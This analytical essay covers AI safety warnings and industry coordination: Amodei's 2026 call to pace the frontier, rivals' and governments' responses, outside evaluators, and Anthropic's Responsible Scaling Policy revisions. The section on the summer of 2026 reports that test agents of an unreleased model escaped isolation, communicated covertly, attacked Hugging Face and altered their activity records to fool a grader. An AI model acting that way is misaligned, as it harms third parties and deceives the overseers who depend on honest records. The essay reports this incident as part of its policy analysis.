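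Other programmers reacted in opposite ways. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, made his own version and planned to release it, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI because he did not want to undermine an early attempt at caution. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates, published a model as large as the one OpenAI was withholding. They had trained it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that others could easily do the same and that researchers needed such models to learn to detect machine-written text.

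Newspapers described GPT-2 as too dangerous to release, and many researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. The delay gave OpenAI nine months to look for misuse, but the warning also drew the attention of people who might copy the model. The copies don't show that the warning backfired, because copying would have been even easier if OpenAI had published the full model in February. The lack of misuse during the delay doesn't show that the delay worked either, since the full model caused no obvious wave of fake news after its release in November.

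In the system card for GPT-4, a document about the model's risks, OpenAI said it was worried that the launch would start a race in which developers lowered their safety standards. Before the launch in March 2023, it had recruited expert forecasters to predict how changes to the timing, publicity and commercial terms would affect this risk. They predicted that waiting another six months and running a quieter publicity campaign than the one for GPT-3 would each reduce the acceleration in AI development.

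OpenAI qualified the second prediction, saying it had learned from recent launches that quiet publicity helps less when a product gives people new abilities they can easily try for themselves. It did not name the launches, but ChatGPT fits the description. OpenAI released it in November 2022 as a modest "research preview", and it became famous within days.

This was a rare attempt to estimate something like a warning effect before publication. It has limited value as evidence because OpenAI published the direction of the forecasts without any figures and called the method experimental. OpenAI also launched GPT-4 only once, so nobody could check what the quieter or later launch would have done. In addition, the forecasters were considering a product launch rather than a warning, and a rival learns far more about what a model can do by trying it than by reading that it is dangerous.

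A week after GPT-4 launched, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all developers to stop training more powerful systems for six months. No leading developer agreed to stop. Elon Musk signed the letter, then announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei suggested that some warnings had done harm. He described the belief that doom is inevitable as both false and self-fulfilling. His impression was that in 2023 and 2024 the least sensible voices had become the most prominent, calling for extreme measures without enough evidence, and that this had made a backlash inevitable. This is plausible, since exaggeration can damage a forecaster's credibility, but governments and investors also had economic reasons to lose interest in restraint.

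### The summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI tested an unreleased model's ability to exploit software flaws. According to La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA*, about 1,200 copies of the model, running as agents that were supposed to work in isolation, found an unauthorised way to communicate. Roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* explains that the agents expected to find some of the test answers there, and that they later altered their activity records to fool the automated grader.

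The incident did little economic damage, but it changed the discussion. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, published an investigation on 26 August. OpenAI paused training of its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for just over two weeks. A public letter was already calling for an international slowdown, and in *How to pace the US frontier* the AI Futures Project's forecasters were working out how the United States might begin one alone. Then Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, saying the company was gambling with people's lives, and appeared on Fox and CNN.

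### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that two things had convinced him that the industry must slow down. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the start of summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

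Amodei used *pacing* to mean slowing the growth of capabilities enough for safety work to keep up, while training and research continued. He thought the 2023 proposal for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. He estimated that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

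His plan had three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately, whatever others did.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competition law may forbid some such agreements, so governments would have to help.
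3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

The third step had four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. Amodei also wanted to preserve the American lead over China through chip export controls, tighter security, and action against *distillation*, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model.

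In his botnet forecast, Amodei described what could happen if AI capabilities kept growing without better safeguards. If no such attack has happened by September 2027, critics may say he was wrong, and supporters may say the industry heeded him. A similar dispute followed the Imperial College report on Covid-19.

### What his rivals said

Altman agreed the same day and promised OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Over the weekend, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct though the details needed work, and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, backed independent auditors. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collects these reactions and contrasts them with 2023, when many industry leaders rejected a pause.

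The supporters agreed on less than the headlines suggested. Altman wrote on the Sunday that developers could begin without waiting for a law or an exemption from competition rules. Hassabis pointed to his own proposal for an industry standards body that would design tests and work with federal agencies. Nadella wanted to slow frontier development but spread AI's benefits faster, and insisted that a handful of organisations should not control the technology.

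Musk's later comments kept even less of the original proposal. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released the model that carried it out.

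Agreeing on social media is easy, so statements that involved a sacrifice would be better evidence that rivals had changed their plans. On the day the essay appeared, Altman told *Fortune* that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, calling a sale "ill-advised" given concerns about safety. But IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes that OpenAI's finance chief had told employees in August that a sale could come as early as 2027, so the announcement may not have delayed anything. It also notes that Anthropic was a major customer for Musk's data centres, so his support came from a supplier as well as a competitor.

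Some objections came from companies that the plan might disadvantage. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, asked whether a few dominant firms in Silicon Valley should set the rules for the world. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that a handful of developers could not solve AI safety behind closed doors. But he did not reject evaluation, and responded by asking for Hugging Face to join Anthropic's group of evaluators, even though OpenAI's agents had attacked his company.

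### Washington's response

President Donald Trump rejected the essay within three days of its publication. Speaking in Ireland, he said that "whoever wins AI wins" and argued that slowing down would give China an advantage. Grech (2026) reports in *Dario Is Right* that Trump later, on 14 September, called the idea a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only safeguard AI needed was a strong and clever president, and that the country already had one.

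Fifteen days later Trump unveiled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six executives signed the one-page agreement: Amodei, Musk, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

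Companies that follow the accord set up four layers of oversight:

- Technical controls monitor what their models can do and whether they are aligned, and prevent them from breaking into other systems unintentionally.
- An internal team checks that the controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
- A committee of independent board members receives reports from both and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

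The third layer resembles the first step of Amodei's plan, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not name a common auditor or a testing method. The accord also sets no limit on how fast companies may advance. Trump therefore accepted part of the monitoring Amodei had asked for, but he refused to slow down and continued to support rapid development and new data centres.

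The list of signatories doesn't reliably show who agreed with the essay. Huang signed, though he had attacked the motives behind AI developers' safety warnings days before the essay appeared. Nadella had supported Amodei and attended the White House meeting, but did not sign. A company can accept outside audits because the president has invited it to a ceremony, because it hopes to avoid stricter rules, or because it wants to slow down.

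Amodei then asked for a law. In November he outlined five principles for one:

- requirements to assess risks
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- pacing of the frontier as a whole

Amodei had been moving in this direction since June, when he published *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The essay compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello, and argued for giving the government power to intervene when a company wants to deploy a dangerous system. California law already required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but neither that law nor the accord limited the pace of progress.

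### Beijing's response

China's government had reason to see Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold China back rather than as a warning. Amodei wanted American developers to slow down together, and to stop Chinese developers from catching up in the meantime. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described his essay as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

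A newspaper editorial does not prove that Chinese officials dismissed the danger. Hanania, in *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, finds their lack of alarm puzzling, given how readily the Chinese state suppresses things it considers harmful. The officials may think the danger is small, or they may be worried but unwilling to say so while the United States restricts their supply of chips.

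*Who gets to set AI's speed?* argues that the export controls undermine the rest of the plan. Its author uses Roussel and colleagues' model to conclude that a lagging country will stop racing only if it comes to fear a catastrophe more. Yet Amodei gave three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident information with Beijing. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because tighter controls could also make a pause less risky for the United States, which would also have to agree to one.

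Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Verification would be difficult under any of these plans. Amodei's model for a speed limit is the SALT agreements of the 1970s, which capped numbers of nuclear missiles. Satellites can count missile silos, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

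The two governments did take a small step in September when, during a Chinese state visit, the White House announced moves to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The essay probably had little to do with this, since officials usually negotiate such measures well before a visit.

### Which promises had anyone kept?

Anthropic kept its promise on evaluators within five weeks, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) on 15 October that METR had begun work. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, but they could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Other evaluators received less access. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the risk of biological and chemical weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

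The freedom to publish had been harder to agree on than the laptops. Reuters reported that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could say because they feared leaks of trade secrets. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the final terms do not let Anthropic veto METR's findings, but Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

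METR soon had to use these terms. On 5 November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this was "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

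If that explanation is right, the evidence was an information hazard, because rivals could have used it to accelerate AI research further. But outsiders also needed it to judge how fast that research was already accelerating. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers can't tell how much each motive contributed. A company reviewing itself would not have had to admit that anything was missing, whereas METR obtained the right to reveal that Anthropic had used its power to redact, and it described the missing evidence in general terms.

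| Promise or proposal | What had come of it by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic gives evaluators employee-like access | METR started in October and published an assessment in November, with large redactions |
| OpenAI does the same | Reuters reported in October that OpenAI was seeking control over what reviewers published |
| The accord's signatories use outside evaluators and board committees | They agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but nobody can enforce the accord |
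| Developers in democratic countries limit their pace together | Amodei outlined a possible law in November |
| The United States and China cooperate | The White House announced moves towards an incident hotline |

Companies made the fastest progress on promises they could keep alone and without slowing down much. None of the completed steps in the table requires anyone to develop AI more slowly. Evaluators could still make a later limit possible by giving each company better reason to trust that its rivals were obeying it. Fudenberg and Koh's model supports this possibility, since firms in the model sustain restraint more easily when they can quickly see what their rivals are doing.

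### How much of this did the essay cause?

As with the engineer's flood forecasts, the effect of Amodei's essay is hard to separate from the effect of the events that prompted it. Those events were the attack on Hugging Face and the acceleration of AI research, and his readers had been following them too.

Several responses had begun before 12 September. OpenAI had already paused training, and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold. Altman wrote that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at the company for weeks. Hanania, who wrote a few days after the essay, credited the shift to the attack, Coxon's resignation and the essay together. He said he had noticed the change when he saw Coxon on television the week before.

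The 2023 letter's call for a slowdown was more strongly worded but had almost no effect on the same companies. By 2026, agents had attacked a real business, and developers had more evidence that AI was speeding up their own work. The new call also came from the head of a leading AI company rather than a campaigning organisation. The comparison therefore suggests that circumstances matter a great deal, but it does not show how much of the new response was due to them.

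The essay's influence is clearest on the question of outside evaluators. Altman adopted the idea within hours, in nearly the same words, and said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. He might have announced something similar anyway after the July attack, but probably not on that day or in that form. The essay's influence on the accord is less certain. The accord includes outside evaluators, which suggests that the proposal had some effect, but its clause about models that break into other systems was a response to the incidents themselves.

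Amodei uses the term "race to the top" for his theory of how one company's good practices spread to others. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says that once a few recruits have done this, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. The mechanism is sensible when developers compete for the same researchers, though the evidence is his own recollection. He also admits that a company has the most influence over its rivals when it is ahead, but staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

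There is little evidence on whether the essay has made a catastrophe less likely. Outside evaluators may catch problems that a company would have missed or hidden. But a reader who learns that AI may soon be able to seize the internet could conclude that his own country must have it first. Trump's remarks in Ireland are consistent with that reasoning, as is Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's comment that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". American officials had described AI as a race with China long before September, though, so the essay may just have given them another occasion to say so.

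### The charge of self-interest

Many replies were about Amodei's motives rather than his forecast. Critics made several separate accusations, and evidence against one is not necessarily evidence against the others.

Some critics say the warnings are advertising. At a conference shortly before the essay appeared, Huang said that AI companies were stressing security problems because they planned to sell security products. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked. A broader version of the charge is that warning that a system could kill everyone also promotes it as capable enough to run a business. Another is that talk of extinction distracts newspapers from present harms, such as plagiarism and data centres' water use.

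**Some critics say the companies want rules that keep competitors out.** The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. After the essay, he told AI companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic". He argued that they could agree not to build superintelligence if they did not want to, and that demanding their favourite regulations first was a form of blackmail. Gomez called the plan "a cartel by any other name". *The American Conservative* argued that only established companies could afford to comply with heavy regulation, so new rivals would never get started. The economist George Stigler made a similar argument in 1971, that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

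**The companies should not be in charge, whatever their motives.** In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei's concern is genuine and agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, and was preparing to sell shares by citing a potential market it estimated at $30 trillion. He concludes that people should take Amodei's warnings seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power.

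Sacks's argument is partly right. A company that stopped alone would leave its competitors to continue, and companies that agreed to stop together might break competition law. But Altman had said that developers need not wait for an exemption before starting work on safety. The companies could therefore do more by themselves than they had done, even if they could not arrange a joint slowdown.

Alexander published his reply to these charges on 15 October. He calls the theories of a corporate plot clearly false, and gives three reasons.

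The first argument is that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics, over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10 per cent or more. Seventy-two per cent wanted safety research to have more priority. Alexander adds that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computer science's highest award with Yann LeCun in 2018, have both devoted themselves to warning about the danger. LeCun, who is not worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Alexander also lists people who gave up money to speak out, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024.

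The second reason is that the executives gave the same warnings before they had anything to sell. Besides the 2013 debate, Alexander cites a 2017 interview in which Amodei, then an ordinary employee at OpenAI, said he hoped that organisations developing AI could learn to cooperate on safety. The same year, Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed that OpenAI build a coalition of developers to avoid an arms race. Hedley later told *The New Yorker* that Brockman kept asking how the coalition would help the company raise money and win.

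Alexander's third reason is that such plots would be incredibly stupid. The events of September give this some support, because it is hard to see why Anthropic would have tried to win over the American government with a proposal that the president was almost certain to reject.

The survey is Alexander's best evidence, because the organisers did not select researchers for being worried. Worried people may have been more willing to answer, though. The former employees are a weaker sample, since people who resign in protest are bound to be more alarmed than those who stay. Hinton is less of an outsider than Alexander suggests, because he worked at Google until he resigned in 2023. Still, the evidence as a whole makes it very unlikely that AI companies invented the danger to sell products.

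This evidence does much less to answer the accusation about regulation. A sincere executive can still prefer rules that suit his company, perhaps without noticing. A survey about the chance of extinction also doesn't show whether the three-step plan is a good way to prevent it. Karpf's objection is unaffected because it doesn't depend on anybody's motives. Alexander's history even helps the critics if Altman is right about Yudkowsky's influence, because then a long and sincere fear of AI is one of the things that led people to build it.

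Motive matters for the warning effect because readers who see the essay as a bid for advantage will take fewer precautions, however great the danger. Outside evaluators can reduce this suspicion if people trust them. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, so a determined sceptic can suspect the reviewers too.

### A warning to investors about warnings

Anthropic warned investors in its October 2026 share prospectus that its public positions may lead officials to treat it with hostility. Companies have to disclose their main risks in a prospectus, since investors can sue if a company hides them. The warning fits what happened the previous month, when the president responded to an essay from Anthropic's chief executive by talking of a conspiracy.

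When Anthropic tells the public that AI is dangerous, it may make AI safer but harm itself by provoking officials who can refuse it contracts or write rules against it. The prospectus lists such statements among the things that could lower the value of the company's shares, which is some evidence against the charge that they are simply advertising. The evidence is modest because lawyers include many remote risks in a prospectus to protect the company from lawsuits, and because a statement can attract some investors while angering some officials.

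The disclosure in Anthropic's prospectus could itself change how officials behave. An official who wants the company to keep quiet learns that it regards his hostility as a danger to its business, which may encourage him to retaliate. But he might also be more careful, because if he did retaliate, the company could point to a risk it had already described in public. Another AI developer deciding whether to publish a warning can read in its rival's prospectus that speaking out can hurt a company's business, and may decide to leave the warning to somebody else.

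## What changes when a company says its restraint depends on its rivals?

Anthropic has also published what it will do if its rivals keep going. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company plans to handle catastrophic risks from its own models. Many readers took the early versions as a promise to stop, alone if necessary, once a model became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy without that promise, arguing that the world could end up less safe if careful developers stop while others continue. Rivals can read that argument too, and what they conclude from it affects whether they continue.

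### The promise to pause

METR, the evaluator that now works inside Anthropic, proposed policies of this kind in 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) says that adopting one should ideally be a "strong and reliable signal" that a developer will notice when continuing has become too dangerous and will react properly.

Anthropic published the first such policy that September. It consisted of *if-then commitments*. For example, if a model could help make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. The safeguards came in numbered AI Safety Levels, such as ASL-2 and ASL-3. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up.

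The promise always had an *escape clause*, a condition that let the company stop keeping it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace how the clause broadened. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, but Anthropic would then have to press the American government to act. The clause was in a footnote, and many people seem to have read the promise as binding. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the original idea and later led the rewrite at Anthropic, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company was responsible for that impression.

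Anthropic had already dropped a smaller promise, made in 2023, to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released its first ASL-3 model after publishing capability thresholds for ASL-4, but not the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a later revision.

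### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Anthropic (2026) had expected its danger thresholds to persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high, and by the time a slow laboratory trial had finished, more powerful models were available. The American government had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the safeguards for later levels looked impossible for one company to put in place alone. RAND, a research institute, says that nobody can currently meet its security standard for stopping the most capable state hackers.

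Karnofsky adds that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement. If staff declared that a model had crossed the next threshold, the company might have to stop work, which would hurt it badly and do the public little good. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed it, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. Any promise that depends on the company's own measurements has this serious defect, because it gives the company a reason to measure badly.

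The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It keeps the existing ASL-3 protections and requires a list of safety goals and a public risk report every three to six months. Stronger protection against theft by foreign governments is now only a recommendation. Anthropic's board and an outside trust that helps choose its directors must approve any decision to go ahead with a dangerous model largely because rivals' models are dangerous anyway. The company must also publish what it knows about its rivals' safeguards and what it has done to encourage regulation.

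### Three promises about competitors

Appendix A of Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) describes three scenarios in which competitors' conduct changes what the company must do. Two concern "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

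| Scenario | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it can, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has, or soon will have, a highly capable model can make such an argument | Match or exceed their overall level of safety, and delay as needed until it does |
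| General upleveling | One competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

The first promise lasts only as long as Anthropic's lead over its rivals. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead and needs ten months to show that its model is safe. It must wait four months, and after that the policy leaves the decision to Anthropic's judgement.

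The second promise depends on the least careful competitor. If each of four relevant competitors has an independent 80 per cent chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all four have them is about 41 per cent. Anthropic also needs strong evidence that they all do, and rivals keep much of their safety work secret.

Suppose Anthropic is level with two rivals, one careful and one careless. It is not in the lead, and not every competitor has strong safeguards, so neither promise to delay applies. Anthropic would have to try to copy the careful rival's affordable measures, but it could carry on in the meantime. Anthropic gave a situation much like this one as its reason for rewriting the policy. The company does say it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix leaves out, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

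### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI also has a competitor clause, but it works in the opposite direction. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, allows the company to loosen its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that this framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

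OpenAI's clause depends on something a rival has already done in public, while Anthropic's 2024 clause could apply as soon as Anthropic expected a rival to pass a threshold. OpenAI's version is better in this respect, because a mistaken forecast could have led Anthropic to lower its safeguards. The duty to make a public admission is also valuable, since it gives other developers a chance to object.

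But OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions hold, and the condition about overall risk may be easy to meet. If a rival's model already gives criminals the help they want, a second model that does the same may add little risk. OpenAI must also be more protective than the other developer, but that may require very little if the other developer is careless. Anthropic's current appendix, by contrast, can only add to what the rest of its policy requires.

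### Forecasts and promises

Central banks have a similar difficulty when they talk about future interest rates. In August 2011 the US Federal Reserve said that economic conditions would probably justify very low rates until at least mid-2013. People could take this as a forecast that the economy would stay weak, which is a reason to spend less, or as a promise of cheap credit, which is a reason to spend more. In 2012 four economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, led by Jeffrey Campbell, called forecasts of this kind *Delphic* guidance, after the oracle at Delphi, and commitments *Odyssean* guidance, after Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without following them.

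Anthropic's policy contains both kinds, along with some statements that are hard to classify.

| What version 3.4 contains | Kind of statement |
|---|---|
| A developer may pause while others go ahead, which "looks likely enough that we want to prepare for it" | Delphic |
| Anthropic expects to keep meeting the recommended standard on simpler chemical and biological weapons, but gives no guarantee | Delphic |
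| Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Odyssean, whatever rivals do |
| Anthropic will delay a highly capable model as needed while it has a clear lead | Odyssean, but conditional |
| Anthropic will grade itself in public on safety goals that are "not hard commitments" | Between the two |
| Anthropic cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations alone | Neither, because it declines to make a promise |

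The last statement matters most to rivals. Anthropic presents it as a consequence of how others may behave, but rivals also learn from it that Anthropic may carry on. Readers who had expected Anthropic to pause alone must therefore revise their view of both Anthropic and the industry.

Karnofsky uses the same image from Homer, regretting that people saw the original policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", since Anthropic could always revise it. Odysseus's ropes held because his sailors had orders not to untie him. At Anthropic, by contrast, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can propose a change, and the board can approve it after consulting the trust. Changing the policy was still not easy, and the rewrite took a year after Karnofsky began pushing for it in February 2025.

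### When the announcement matters

Whether such a statement affects rivals depends on how they rank the possible outcomes. Suppose two companies each choose whether to pause or continue, and each scores the result from 0 to 4. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each company does better by continuing, whatever the other does, but both prefer pausing together to racing together. The tables show one company's score.

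| Prisoner's dilemma | The other pauses | The other continues |
|---|---|---|
| **It pauses** | 3 | 0 |
| **It continues** | 4 | 1 |

In a *stag hunt*, both companies do best if they both pause. The name comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a deer if they all stay at their posts, though any of them may leave to chase a hare.

| Stag hunt | The other pauses | The other continues |
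|---|---|---|
| **It pauses** | 4 | 0 |
| **It continues** | 3 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a forecast that nobody will pause doesn't change a company's choice, because the company would have continued even if it expected its rival to pause. In the stag hunt, the same forecast can decide the outcome. If a company thinks its rival will pause with probability q, pausing is worth 4q and continuing is worth 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q, so it should pause if q is above one half.

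Suppose the company puts q at 60 per cent. It will pause, because it expects 2.4 from pausing and 2.2 from continuing. Then the rival announces that it doubts anyone will stop, and the company lowers q to 40 per cent. It now expects 1.6 from pausing and 1.8 from continuing, so it continues, and the announcement has helped cause the outcome the rival predicted.

A conditional commitment can help in both games. If one company keeps a promise to pause exactly when the other does, neither can race ahead while its rival waits. In the prisoner's dilemma, the other company must then choose between a joint pause, worth 3, and a joint race, worth 1, so it pauses. This works only if the other company believes the promise and each can check whether the other has paused.

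The starting point also matters. Williams and Freund observe that the old policy started with strong future safeguards and let Anthropic lower them if competitors did not match them. The new one starts lower and adds safeguards if competitors do the same or if Anthropic has a clear lead. Two evenly matched companies that both had the old policy would keep their strong safeguards, because neither would have grounds to lower them. Under the new policy, each could wait for the other to go first. Karnofsky expects that Anthropic would publicise any strong assurance it achieved against misaligned models, or share the evidence privately, and thinks that if other companies did likewise, the promises would help to prevent a race to the bottom. But he says this part of the policy signals intentions rather than solving the coordination problem, and he rates both its benefits and its costs as fairly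 low.

### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to its president, so he is not neutral, but he answered the obvious objections at length. Asked whether Anthropic was signalling a race to the bottom, he replied that the implied promise to pause had done little good, because it distorts planning at a company that takes the danger seriously, and a company that made it only to look good would drop it as soon as it became burdensome. He did not believe that any leading developer would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy, so he saw little harm in admitting it. He thought that waiting until the last moment would have sent a much worse signal, because rivals would have seen Anthropic abandon its promise just when it became inconvenient.

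Karnofsky also denied that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. He argued that some companies close behind the leaders would see a lone pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". This argument is incomplete, because a rival in a prisoner's dilemma would also exploit a lone pause. For the race to be a different game, these companies must prefer everyone racing to everyone pausing, perhaps because they think the danger is small or do not want to be stuck in second place. Game theorists call this situation *deadlock*. If Karnofsky is right about these companies, no promise from Anthropic will stop them, and a pessimistic forecast will not make them behave any worse.

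Karnofsky wrote that regulators might draw either of two conclusions from the rewrite. They might decide that companies' talk of safety means little, since the companies don't intend to follow their own recommendations unless others do too. Or they might conclude that companies can't keep the risks low without regulation. He considers both conclusions mostly true and counts this in favour of the new policy. That is a good reason to be honest with regulators, but it doesn't show which conclusion they will act on.

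His strongest argument is against pausing alone. He grants that stopping could be a credible signal of danger, but argues that other companies are more likely to accept a pause backed by regulation if they do not expect to win without one, and that a leading company is more convincing when it proposes that everyone stop than when it has already stopped competing. In the political climate of February 2026, he expected a lone pause to make Anthropic "look deluded and over-alarmist" while encouraging its rivals and helping them raise money and recruit staff. He thought a lone pause might become the right choice later, but that nobody could specify in advance when.

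### The critics' case

Critics replied that Karnofsky was treating political will as a given, when it depends partly on what leading developers say. If the companies that know most about AI call a pause unrealistic, politicians have less reason to propose one. One commenter wanted Anthropic to announce that a pause was possible and desirable, and that the world should work towards it. Williams and Freund similarly argue that a company should push harder for regulation if it believes only collective action can control the danger. Another commenter noted that the European Union's code of practice for AI already calls for companies to go ahead only if they judge the largest risks acceptable, so regulation had come closer to the old policy than Karnofsky suggested.

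A further objection is that a company is cautious only if it acts cautiously. Anthropic argues that if careful companies stop, careless ones will set the pace. But a company that keeps up with careless rivals by taking the same risks is no longer careful, and the world gains nothing from having it at the front. This objection is sound, but it does not apply if the company continues at the same speed while guarding its models better or spending more on safety research. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on what it does with its position among the leading companies.

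Some people had also relied on the earlier promise. One critic said Anthropic employees had repeatedly told him the policy was binding, and another said people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specific examples. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it broke its word in practice, but he still considers the promises broken. He says this has made trust and coordination harder among developers and between developers and governments.

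The loss of trust seems to do more harm than any direct encouragement to rivals, who had little reason to be surprised. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. People who had believed the promise, including some Anthropic had hoped to recruit or persuade, had to revise their beliefs much more. They now have less reason to believe the promises in Appendix A, which can influence a rival only if the rival expects Anthropic to keep them.

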